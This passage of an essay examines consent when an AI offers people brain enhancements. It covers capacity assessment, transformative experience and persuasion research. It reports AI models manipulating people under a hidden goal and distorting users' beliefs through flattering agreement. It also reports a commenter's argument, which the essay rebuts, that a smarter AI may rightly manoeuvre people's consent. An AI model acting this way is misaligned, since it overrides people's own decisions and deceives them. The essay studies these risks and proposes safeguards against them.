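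This argument weakens the liberal case insofar as that case treats a user's choice as evidence of her interests. It is less damaging to the view that adults have a right to take unwise risks, but even that view requires users to know roughly what they are taking. Polaris expresses cautious optimism about medical consultations and online health services, which suggests that the remedy is better information rather than a ban. An aligned AI could supply that information to everyone, though Ana would still need some way to check it with outsiders.

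### The sliding scale

An assessor who wrongly finds that a person has decision-making capacity leaves her unprotected, and one who wrongly finds that she lacks it takes away her power to direct her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes both mistakes as moral failures.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Daniel Brock proposed a sliding scale, on which riskier decisions require more capacity. Pugh gives the example of Joe, who has an early cancer and needs safe surgery that may save his life. If Joe scores 65 out of 100 on a test of capacity, and the scale requires 50 to accept the surgery and 80 to refuse it, he would be judged to have the capacity to accept it but not to refuse it.

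Scholars disagree about that result. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, found 41 publications that took a position on the scale, 22 of which supported it. Supporters point out that doctors already assess patients' capacity more closely when they refuse life-saving treatment. Critics reply that Joe needs to understand the same facts whichever answer he gives. They also fear that a doctor who dislikes a patient's answer can call it risky, raise the standard for capacity and find the patient incapable.

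A finding of capacity can depend on an estimate of risk. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* described a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. One assessor found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. After a therapist explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The new information about the food seems to have changed the finding, though different people made the two assessments and other support may have contributed.

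An AI could take this much further with Ben. The more it expects the enhancement to benefit him, the more it thinks he would lose by refusing, and so the more capacity it would require of him to refuse. If the expected benefit were large enough, no ordinary human mind could meet the requirement, and only people who had already accepted the enhancement would count as competent to turn it down.

Defenders of the scale could answer that Joe may die if he refuses, while Ben stays as he is. If the scale counted only losses from a person's current state, Ana's acceptance of two permanent changes would need more scrutiny than Ben's refusal. This answer works if the AI treats a missed benefit differently from a harm, which a system built to maximise expected welfare would not do.

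Pugh would apply the same standard of capacity whether a person consents or refuses, and would demand better evidence that the person meets it as the stakes rise. He adapts the case of Elliot, an old man who agrees to enter a care home and then changes his mind after a fall, when he seems confused. His carers could consult a specialist in old-age psychiatry, or ask his daughter about his long-held views. Better evidence can correct both kinds of mistake, finding capacity where it is absent and missing it where it is present, whereas a higher standard reduces the first kind but increases the second. Some object that a laxer test is simply a lower standard. Pugh answers that an easy exam lets more students pass without making them more learned.

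This is a better model for an AI, though it is still open to abuse. A refusal that looks risky would attract more investigation than an acceptance, and an AI could keep assessing Ben until he gave in. Pugh notes that close scrutiny can distress people and erode their trust in their own judgment. One safeguard would be to have someone other than the AI assess Ben's capacity before anyone knows whether he will accept or refuse.

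### When an option has no counterpart in human experience

Everything so far assumes that someone can describe the change in terms Ana understands. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers what happens when nobody can. He imagines humans who serve ants as faithfully as people hope AI will serve them, and writes their memoirs under different rules.

Under one rule, the humans may only inform the ants. They manage to convey where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, so the ants have no defence when a fungus arrives. Disclosure fails here even though the humans hide nothing. Under another rule, the humans may act, but only in ways that an ant could recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony but can't develop a fungicide, and many colonies collapse.

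In a later memoir, the humans resort to hypothetical consent. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the proposal would be a different creature.

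Conitzer deliberately leaves cognitive enhancement out of his thought experiment. With it, the humans could make the ants clever enough to understand disease and then ask them about the fungicide. But the ants would first have to agree to become clever, and they could not understand that proposal either.

In *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026), the neurotechnologist Tomer Fekete compares an adult judging the life of a radically enhanced person with a toddler judging whether adult life is worth living. More information would not help the toddler much, because she lacks the experiences needed to understand it. Fekete thinks adults could end up in a similar position.

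Unlike ants, people can know that something is beyond them, which matters a great deal for consent. Ana can ask how many people regretted the change and what they gave up, and she can decide that she doesn't want to become someone she can't imagine. Conitzer also allows that talented people might still be able to understand a future AI with enough effort and help, though he finds this hard to believe.

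Whether Ana can consent to a general direction of change without grasping the details depends on which details she lacks. She doesn't need to know how the procedure works, any more than patients need to know how an anaesthetic works. She can also accept a known risk without knowing how it will turn out for her. The harder cases are changes whose results she can't imagine from the inside, as with what philosophers call transformative experiences, and changes she has no concepts for.

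The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two defences of consent without understanding. Some philosophers hold that such consent is valid if the researchers were honest and fair and gave the person a real opportunity to understand. That seems right for a patient who ignores a clear explanation, but Ana would have had no such opportunity, because no explanation could have made her understand. Others hold that consent remains valid if the person knows how little she understands and still prefers to go ahead. This defence fits Ana better, because it relies on something she can know.

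General consent still needs a limit. If Ana agrees to "whatever improvement you judge best", she rules out nothing and hands the decision to the AI, whereas agreeing to "a better memory for names, dates and texts" rules out a great deal. General consent can therefore work as permission if she sets its boundaries in terms she understands, for example by requiring that she still recognise and care about her brother and that the AI ask again before each stage. But it is very weak evidence that the change will suit her, because she can't compare her values with a result she can't picture.

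Boundaries can also exclude good things. In another of Conitzer's memoirs, the humans treat the ant hill as sacred and never alter it, while they fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting ants. The ants might have liked to live on those planets too, in slightly different hills. Ana's limits could likewise keep her from something she would have loved. But she may reasonably accept that loss if the alternative is to let the AI decide what she would have loved.

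### Children and others who cannot consent

Some people can't give even general consent. When an adult has lost the capacity to decide, doctors follow instructions she wrote earlier or turn to someone who can decide on her behalf. These arrangements suit treatment, which usually aims to restore something she had, but they are a poor fit for enhancement because few people leave instructions about it and it isn't urgent.

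The most persuasive exception to requiring consent would be a change that gave someone the capacity to decide. Imagine a woman with a severe intellectual disability who, after one reversible stage, could understand what the remaining stages would do. The AI would carry out the first stage without her consent so that it could then ask her whether to continue or go back. But if she pushed the device away, the AI should probably not proceed. People commonly treat a refusal of bodily interference as binding even when the person refusing could not validly consent to it.

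Others have to decide for children. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that a child has a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off options she will be entitled to choose among once she has grown up. Fekete applies this right to the brain and cites work from 2014 by Maslen and colleagues, who argue for more caution with enhancement in children than with treatment. A child whose developing brain is stimulated may gain one ability but lose another that she would have needed later. A sick child may have good reason to run that risk, but a healthy child has more to lose. Fekete adds that studies of brain stimulation in children offer some evidence that the tested protocols are safe, but too little long-term evidence to judge ambitious changes to personality and values.

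One reply is that education also shapes a child without her consent. Parents and teachers choose her experiences and form her habits long before she can object, and schooling physically changes her brain. Fekete accepts the comparison and concludes that direct changes to the brain extend parents' powers without creating a new kind of authority. He thinks parents could even come to owe their children a safe, reliable and accessible enhancement, as they now owe them schooling.

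The comparison also shows what would be wrong with some enhancements. Fekete imagines parents who make a child unusually compliant or fiercely competitive. Bad schools already try to produce compliant children, and critics object that this serves the adults. But a child can resist a teacher, or meet a better one the following year. She could not resist a change to her brain in the same way, and if it had made her compliant, she might never want to. For the same reason, her later approval would not prove that her parents chose well.

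A child's right to an open future makes more sense as a protection for the abilities she needs in order to choose than as a guarantee of every option. It can't keep every option open, because any upbringing closes some. A child who grows up speaking only Welsh, for example, will probably never sound like a native speaker of Japanese. If the right protects the ability to choose, parents could improve a child's reasoning even if this might lead her to question the family's religion, because she could still weigh the arguments and stay. They could not dull her response to prayer, or strengthen it so much that she was unable to leave.

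If an enhancement works as well at eighteen as at eight, parents can wait and let their daughter decide. If it works only in a young brain, waiting takes the choice from her just as enhancing her would, so her parents have to judge whether she will need the ability whatever life she chooses.

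## Consent when the AI can predict and shape the answer

Asking a child what she wants does not always give her much say, because an adult who knows her well can often arrange to get the answer he prefers. Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, uses the example of a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. If he mentions the park but not the swimming pool, she will ask for the park. Saying nothing doesn't help, because he knows what she will do then too. Kumar concludes that a stronger party can produce any sign that it respects someone's wishes, even inadvertently. For example, the babysitter might fall into the habit of using the tone of voice that gets a quick yes.

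Kumar sets aside selfish motives and asks how someone who has great power over another person, and acts out of love or moral conviction, would respect that person's autonomy. An aligned AI would be in that position with Ana. *Consent across power differentials* lists several forms of power: physical force and resources, the support of others, intelligence, speed, and knowledge or experience. The AI could shape Ana's answer using only the last three. A commenter on the post adds that power in one area can carry over into another, as when a boss has a relationship with an employee. If the AI also helped Ana's school assess its teachers, she might be afraid to turn down its offer.

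A power imbalance alone does not make consent impossible. Rees and Ichikawa argue in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs* that a relationship between a professor and a student can be wrong even when the student consents. Similarly, Ana could consent to an offer from an AI far more capable than she is, but it is hard to tell whether she has.

Kumar tentatively suggests some remedies. One is recourse, meaning room for the weaker party to object, change her mind and realise things she could not have foreseen when she agreed. Others are continuing dialogue, joint decisions, and reducing the difference in power as far as possible. But dialogue also gives the AI more chances to learn what influences Ana. And although enhancement would reduce the difference in power, she would have to consent to it while that difference was greatest.

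Telling the AI to avoid undue influence may not be enough either. Another commenter on *Consent across power differentials* observes that powerful people who dislike flattery still attract flatterers, who learn to disguise their flattery. An AI rewarded for getting consent that looks free could likewise learn to hide its influence rather than avoid it.

### What a yes shows

Suppose an AI offers enhancements to 100 people, and the offer suits half of them. If the AI presents the offer even-handedly, 80 per cent of the people it suits accept, as do 20 per cent of the rest. If the AI chooses every word to get a yes, those figures rise to 98 and 90 per cent.

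| | Even-handed presentation | Optimised persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable offers accepted, out of 50 | 40 | 49 |
| Unsuitable offers accepted, out of 50 | 10 | 45 |
| Chance that an accepted offer is suitable | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% | 49 ÷ 94 ≈ 52% |

Each offer had a 50 per cent chance of being suitable before anyone answered, so the AI learns almost nothing about whether an offer is suitable from a yes obtained by optimised persuasion. With persuasion, nine more people accept an offer that suits them and 35 more accept one that doesn't.

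Persuasion makes a person's yes a less reliable sign that an offer suits them when it works almost as well for unsuitable offers as for suitable ones. If the AI raised acceptance of suitable offers to 98 per cent and left acceptance of unsuitable ones at 20 per cent, an accepted offer would be 83 per cent likely to be suitable, which is higher than when the AI presents offers even-handedly. So an AI can argue for an enhancement without making the person's answer less informative, provided its arguments are much more persuasive when the enhancement is suitable.

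An aligned AI might say that it rarely makes unsuitable offers. Suppose 95 of its 100 offers are suitable. People accept one of the five unsuitable offers after an even-handed presentation, and four or five after optimised persuasion. Asking for consent was supposed to prevent the AI's mistakes, and persuasion lets nearly all of them through. But people also decline 19 suitable offers after an even-handed presentation, compared with about two after persuasion. If a suitable enhancement helps as much as an unsuitable one harms, persuasion does more good overall.

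A third commenter on Kumar's post draws that conclusion. The commenter argues that requiring consent assumes each person is the best available judge of her own well-being, but a much more intelligent being that cared about her would be a better judge. It would therefore be right for that being to manoeuvre her into things she would agree to if she were as intelligent. But consent is also permission, so the AI needs Ana's consent even if it is the better judge, and an answer it has engineered does not count as permission. The argument also depends on the 95 per cent figure, which Ana would have to accept on the AI's word.

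### How persuasive AI systems are

Today's systems are already persuasive, though far from a 90 per cent success rate with bad offers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 76,977 British adults how far they agreed with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their minds, and everyone rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

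Information about the listener made the models less than one point more persuasive. They were most persuasive when told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, which give people something to reason about. But under that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62 per cent were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. Whatever caused them, Ana could not check 25 claims about her brain in nine minutes.

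These systems are more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set newer models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved their listeners by 8.3 points, and the AI moved its listeners by 4.6 points more. After eight hours of coaching based on the AI's own replies, 43 of the debaters tried again and still lost. They matched the AI only when it had to write at human speed and in messages of about 50 words instead of nearly 300. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity.

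An AI can also change what people do without changing their opinions to the same degree. In one of the two studies reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Across the versions of the conversation, the effect on signing was unrelated to the effect on support for the petition. An AI might therefore get Ana's signature without convincing her of much.

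The closest parallel to an unsuitable offer is a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro let 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to keep. They secretly chose a fifth of the books at random to count as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to whether a book suited the reader. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people picked one. When a chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2 per cent did, and fewer than one in four of these readers noticed any bias. Warning people in advance and marking the books "Sponsored" lowered the figure only to 55.5 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Telling Ana that the AI favours enhancement would be honest, but these results suggest it might not protect her much.

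Persuasion works much less well when the persuader has to wait for the subject to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, on the same kind of scale as the drug effects described earlier. For four in ten people in the stealth group, the subject never came up. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. But Ana's case is more like the single conversation, because nobody can ask for her consent to an enhancement without raising the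 subject.

All these experiments concern opinions, donations or small purchases. People may resist much harder when someone proposes to alter their brains, and no experiment has tested that. The AI imagined here would also be far more capable than the ones in the experiments.

### Manipulation and rational persuasion

A good AI adviser will sometimes change a person's mind, which is not wrong in itself. Rational persuasion gives her reasons and evidence that she can examine and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses or exploits her reasoning. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), but they agree much less about which influences count as manipulation.

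The encyclopedia groups the main theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The AI could manipulate Ana in any of these ways. It could raise the subject when she was too tired to think, exaggerate how far she would fall behind her colleagues, or ask her every morning until she gave in.

One popular definition of manipulation is hidden influence. This fits the tired evening and the exaggeration but not the daily requests, since people notice nagging. Another definition is any non-rational influence, which seems too broad. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet appeals to feeling, but few people would call it manipulative. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) also finds that neither hiddenness nor bypassing reason reliably identifies manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers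 still disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, mention selected truths as a case where there may be no sharp line between rational persuasion and manipulation. The AI might tell Ana about ten teachers who flourished after enhancement and leave out the three who lost their faith. The stories would all be true, and she might reason well from them, but the AI would still be exploiting her reasoning by controlling which facts she had.

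The book experiment suggests that it is too weak a test to ask whether a person would still accept the influence after learning how it worked. After the readers had chosen, Salvi and colleagues let them swap their book for a dollar, then revealed the sponsorship and offered the swap again. The disclosure lowered the share who kept their book by only about five percentage points. Most of those who had wanted to keep the book still did, although the chatbot had promoted it for a reason that had nothing to do with them. The calculation above suggests a better test, which is whether the influence would have worked about as well if the offer had been bad for her. The ten happy stories fail this test, because the AI could collect ten such stories about almost any enhancement.

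An AI may manipulate people without being told to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About two-thirds of them discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the model Gemini 3 Pro, and the rest read short written arguments or reviews. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. When they also told it to use manipulative techniques, 30.3 per cent of its replies in the policy discussions contained one. When they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8 per cent of its policy replies still contained one, mostly an appeal to fear or guilt or the disparagement of other people.

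The version told to manipulate was often no more effective than the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change in belief. Counting such appeals is therefore a poor way to measure how much an AI has changed someone's answer, and an AI that used none might still have changed it a lot. The effects were weakest for supplements, the topic closest to medicine. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it less engaging. They also note that the written reviews they used for comparison were unusually persuasive on that topic.

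### Influence that people ask for

In everyday use, people often invite the AI's influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards.

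Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would still be about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software. Distorted beliefs usually came from flattering agreement, and much less often from outright invention. People asked whether their suspicions were right, Claude agreed emphatically, and they built on its answer. Others asked it to judge their partners or write their messages for them. Some sent the messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

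Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. They gave below-average ratings to conversations in which they had acted against their own values, probably because the signs of that in a transcript often include regret. An AI that judged its treatment of Ana by her approval could therefore miss the cases in which she had not noticed anything wrong.

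This evidence has limits. People who leave ratings are not typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The classifiers were versions of Claude, although more than 95 per cent of their severity ratings fell within one level of a human's. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a system that scores an assistant's replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common such answers were. Training on approval may therefore not encourage this behaviour, but selecting for approval did little to reduce it in this test.

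If Ana told the AI "you know better than me, just tell me what to do", a direct answer might please her, but if she then agreed to the enhancement, her consent would have come from the AI. Before answering, the AI could ask what she would miss most if the enhancement went badly.

### Safeguards on the offer

The AI can easily check whether its wording is determining a person's answer by asking the same question in several fair ways. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. The AI could tell Ana one week that 30 in 100 people like her would lose their faith, and the next week that 70 in 100 would keep it. If she says yes to one version and no to the other, her answer depends on the wording, and she hasn't yet authorised anything.

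Asking again helps only if each offer is presented fairly. Using the figures in the table and treating the two answers as independent, two yeses would make suitability 94 per cent likely if the offers were even-handed, but only 54 per cent likely if they were optimised. People remember what they said, so real answers are not independent and the gain would be smaller in both cases. An AI that could predict Ana's answers could also choose several versions that looked different but all produced a yes, so someone other than the AI should write the versions.

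An independent adviser could do this and could also talk to Ana without the AI. The adviser should not benefit if she accepts, and should see her before the AI tries to persuade her, since a warning that came with the persuasion did little to help the book buyers. A second copy of the same AI would not be independent, because it would probably share the first one's mistakes. A human doctor would be independent, but might have to rely on the AI for the facts and would be as open to persuasion as anyone else. But a doctor who has watched other patients go through the five stages would have some knowledge that did not come from the AI.

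Ana should also hear the best case against the enhancement, from an advocate as able as the one in favour. If the AI argued for it and Ben argued against it, the AI would probably win whether or not it was right, as it did against the debaters. Two equally capable AIs would be a fairer match. Jones and Bergen suggest that persuasion on both sides might cancel out, which would leave Ana with roughly her original view but better informed. She might also be exhausted by two streams of claims that she could not check. Limiting both advocates to short messages at human speed would help, since the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared under those limits.

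Developers can address one cause of the problem by removing any reward for acceptance. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring system to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and had a chatbot send the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for less accuracy. An AI rewarded in training whenever someone accepted an enhancement could also become more persuasive and less accurate. Its developers could instead reward it for how well people understood the offer, as measured by an independent test, and value a well-informed refusal as highly as a well-informed acceptance.

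An aligned AI would still have a motive to influence Ana's answer, because it cares about her and thinks the enhancement would help her. In the DeepMind experiment, a goal was enough to produce some manipulation. Besides writing rules against manipulation, developers could divide the work between two systems. One would judge whether the enhancement suits Ana, and the other would present it without knowing which answer the first favours or which words would sway her. Some of what the AI knows about her would then go unused. The AI could still use that knowledge to explain things in terms she understands, for example by comparing a memory change with learning a lesson by heart, if an outsider checked that the comparison did not favour either answer.

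### Whether a neutral presentation is possible

These safeguards assume that some presentations are fairer than others. Defenders of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented that make one option more likely) often reply that no presentation is neutral. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either survival or death first. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, attributes to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein the general argument that every choice has to be presented somehow, so shaping choices is inevitable and objecting to it is pointless.

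The AI can't avoid influencing Ana with its choice of words, but that doesn't entitle it to choose them based on the answer they will produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but he still isn't entitled to push a rival candidate out of the door.

Koralus also doubts that framing matters as often as the argument assumes. Researchers have had to work hard to find large and reliable framing effects, and some shrink as people gain experience. So for many choices, a wide range of equivalent descriptions would lead to about the same result, and any of them would be fair enough. This is less reassuring with a very capable AI, which might find framing effects that human researchers have missed.

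The objection is harder to answer when the AI can predict the response. The surgeon can choose a wording without knowing what the patient will do, but if the AI knows that Ana will accept after one fair description and refuse after another, it seems to be deciding for her whichever it picks. It could instead choose by a rule that ignores the prediction, such as drawing one of the fair descriptions at random, using the same one for everybody, or letting Ana decide how she wants to have the offer described. The wording would still affect her answer, but the AI would no longer be using it to steer her towards the answer it preferred. Over many people, a random choice would also preserve most of the difference between how often they accept good offers and how often they accept bad ones, which is what makes their answers informative.

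Some people's answers will still depend on which fair description they hear. Kumar considers the possibility that wishes are not solid enough to be what we should respect. That may be true of some wishes at some times, and Ana may not yet have a settled view about risking her faith for a better memory. The AI should not settle the question for her by choosing the description that gets a yes. It could show her that her answer changes with the wording, leave her mind as it is, and let her work out why.

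## Changes that alter the values used to judge them

Suppose Ana does settle her view and puts numbers on it. On a scale from 0 to 100, she rates staying as she is at 50, being enhanced and keeping her faith at 80, and being enhanced without it at 10. With a 30 per cent risk of losing her faith, the expected value of accepting is

(0.70 × 80) + (0.30 × 10) = 59.

This is more than 50, so she accepts. She would refuse if the risk were above about 43 per cent, because the sum would then be less than 50.

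But the enhancement could also change her ratings. If Ana loses her faith, she will rate her new life 90 and her old one 40. If she keeps it, we can assume that her ratings stay as they are. Whether she should accept then depends on whose ratings count:

| Rule | 30% risk of losing her faith | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Use Ana's present expected value | Accept (59 against 50) | Refuse (10 against 50) |
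| Trust her later approval | Accept | Accept (90 against 40) |
| Let her present self veto any outcome she rejects | Refuse | Refuse |

All three rules use the same predictions. An AI could therefore predict exactly how Ana will feel and still not know whether to call the enhancement an improvement.

### Whether Ana can rate a life she has never lived

Some philosophers doubt that Ana can do even the first sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, an experience can transform someone by teaching her what something is like when nothing else could have taught her, or by changing her core preferences and goals. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that having a first child usually does both.

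Paul compares a prospective parent with Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until she sees red, she doesn't know what seeing it is like, so she can't tell whether she will find it delightful or terrifying. Paul's argument can be set out like this:

1. To choose rationally by expected value, a person needs at least a rough value for each relevant outcome.
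2. If she is choosing by what her life would be like, those values depend on what it would be like to live each outcome.
3. She can't know what a transformative experience is like until she has had it.
4. So she has no good grounds for giving it a value.
5. So she can't rationally choose it, or reject it, on the basis of what it would be like.

By this argument, deciding to stay childless because parenthood sounds miserable is no more rational than deciding to have a child because it sounds fulfilling. Rules for choosing under ignorance don't help. One such rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but a person still needs values to judge which outcome is worst.

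If Ana has believed in God all her life, her score of 10 for a life without faith looks like a guess, and the 90 is only the AI's forecast. But Paul's argument doesn't affect other grounds for choosing. Ana might refuse because she thinks she owes God her loyalty, whatever unbelief would be like.

The third premise has drawn the most criticism. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling knows a lot about parenthood. Ana may likewise have had months of doubt. Paul answers that a person whose earlier experience was similar enough has already been through the transformation.

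Other critics argue that we can know an experience's value without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe, so it seems rational to look. Paul replies that someone who looks for this reason is relying on other people's valuations, not on what the experience would be like for her. That may be so, but Paul thereby concedes that the choice can be rational. The example is less helpful in Ana's case because the people who recommend her enhancement may be judging it by standards that the enhancement gave them.

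Sarah Moss argues that someone can apply a statistic about people in general to herself only if she can rule out belonging to an unusual group. If Ana prays every day, and people who do so lose their faith 60 per cent of the time, her expected value drops to 38 and she should refuse. So she needs to know whose experience the AI's 30 per cent figure is based on.

### Aspiring to values one does not yet have

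Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovery, so Ana would ask whether she wants to find out who she would become. The choice is then rational for anyone who wants that enough, but Ana still has no way to prefer one discovery to another. Discovery also seems a weak reason to risk something she shares with her family and her congregation.

Agnes Callard has a better account of how people come to value new things, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who decides to learn about wine can't yet taste what makes a good wine good. She has only a dim idea of what she is after, but it gets clearer as she practises. Callard calls this process aspiration, and she calls the learner's reasons "proleptic", meaning that they are provisional and aim at a good the learner can't yet fully appreciate. Callard thinks much of parenthood is like this too, because people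 often spend years preparing for it, so the change is less abrupt than Paul's argument suggests.

Aspiration could justify some of what Ana is considering. If she wants to understand theology better than she can now, she can reasonably accept help reaching an understanding she can't yet imagine. But she doesn't aspire to lose her faith. On Callard's account, she can therefore treat the loss as a risk worth running, but the AI can't count it as a success merely because she is happy afterwards.

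The wine lover's taste also changes through her own efforts. Along the way, she can notice that she is bored or only trying to impress her friends, and give up. A procedure that installed the taste overnight would give her the same preferences without those chances to give up. The AI could preserve some of those chances by giving Ana time between stages to use her new abilities and decide what she thinks of them.

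### Averaging the selves

In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) considers whether such conflicts are really about values. A woman prefers a rollercoaster to a steam train at twenty, but prefers the train at ninety. She may have wanted physical pleasure all along, while her body changed. Similarly, Ana may want to live by the truth about God before and after the change. If an argument convinced her that there is no God, her new life would then satisfy a desire she always had. This explanation fails if one of the stages simply dulls her response to prayer. Pettigrew also doubts that parents have a constant desire of this kind, because it is hard to identify one shared by a person who wants to stay childless and the devoted parent she becomes.

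Pettigrew spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child and then wrote a book, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, about how to make such choices. His answer is to treat a person as a group of selves at different times, who have to decide together. Each outcome gets a weighted average of the values that her past, present and future selves give it, where the future selves are those who would live that outcome. For simplicity, leave out Ana's past selves and let *w* be the weight on her later self. Life without faith then scores

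10(1 − *w*) + 90*w* = 10 + 80*w*.

Staying as she is still scores 50, and being enhanced with her faith still scores 80.

| Weight on later Ana | Score for life without faith | Highest acceptable risk of losing faith |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 43% |
| 1/4 | 30 | 60% |
| 1/2 | 50 | 100% |

If Ana's present and later ratings get equal weight, she should be indifferent between her present life and the certain loss of her faith. If her later ratings get more than half the weight, she should accept the loss. The method gives a sensible range of compromises, but her ratings don't determine the weight, so an AI that chooses the weight will often be choosing the answer too.

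Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats Ana's future self like another person whose interests she must balance against her own, when the difficulty was for Ana to see that self as herself. Paul also objects that the method assumes Ana's present and future selves use the same scale. If her future self gives higher numbers for the same value, so that her 90 is worth 70 on the present scale, equal weights give a life without faith a value of only 40, and Ana should refuse if the risk is above 75 per cent. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match the scales, but whether any such comparison succeeds is an open question.

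The method has a further problem when the adviser can affect the result. Pettigrew designed it for people who have to predict how they will change. An AI might be able to decide how contented Ana will be after the change, and the more contented it makes her, the higher the change will score.

### Why neither judge can have the last word

The expectation that someone will later approve of a choice is often some reason to make it. People who drag themselves out for a run on a cold evening, for example, are usually glad they went. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, uses a case adapted from Harman to show how badly this reasoning can go wrong. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months, her child will face no such risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will come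 to love that particular child, won't wish she had had a different one, and so will be glad she didn't wait. The fact that she will be glad is a bad reason for her to conceive now.

Agreement among people who have already changed doesn't fix this. *Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) describes someone who has a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends and relatives have become vampires, and they tell her it is wonderful. They may be right, but they are judging by the values they have as vampires. Similarly, a hundred contented people who had lost their faith would be poor judges of whether losing it was good for them by their old standards.

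Giving the earlier self a veto over every outcome she rejects would be far too strong, even if she would not regard the later self as herself. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he ever loses his ideals. If Ana feels this way about her faith, the 90 will belong to someone she does not regard as herself, and she gains nothing from it. But a veto would stop her from accepting even a one per cent risk of such an outcome, although by her own present ratings a 30 per cent risk is worth taking.

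Fekete argues that neither the earlier self's judgment nor the later self's can settle every case. An absolute veto for the earlier self would rule out transformations that people deliberately seek. Giving the later self the last word would make almost any intervention look successful, because the intervention can produce the approval. In one of his examples, someone asks for relief from anxiety and then stops valuing the caution that the anxiety gave her. In another, someone asks to feel less grief and comes to care less about the relationship she was grieving for. Both may be content, but Fekete argues that their contentment is part of what has to be judged, so it can't also serve as an independent check.

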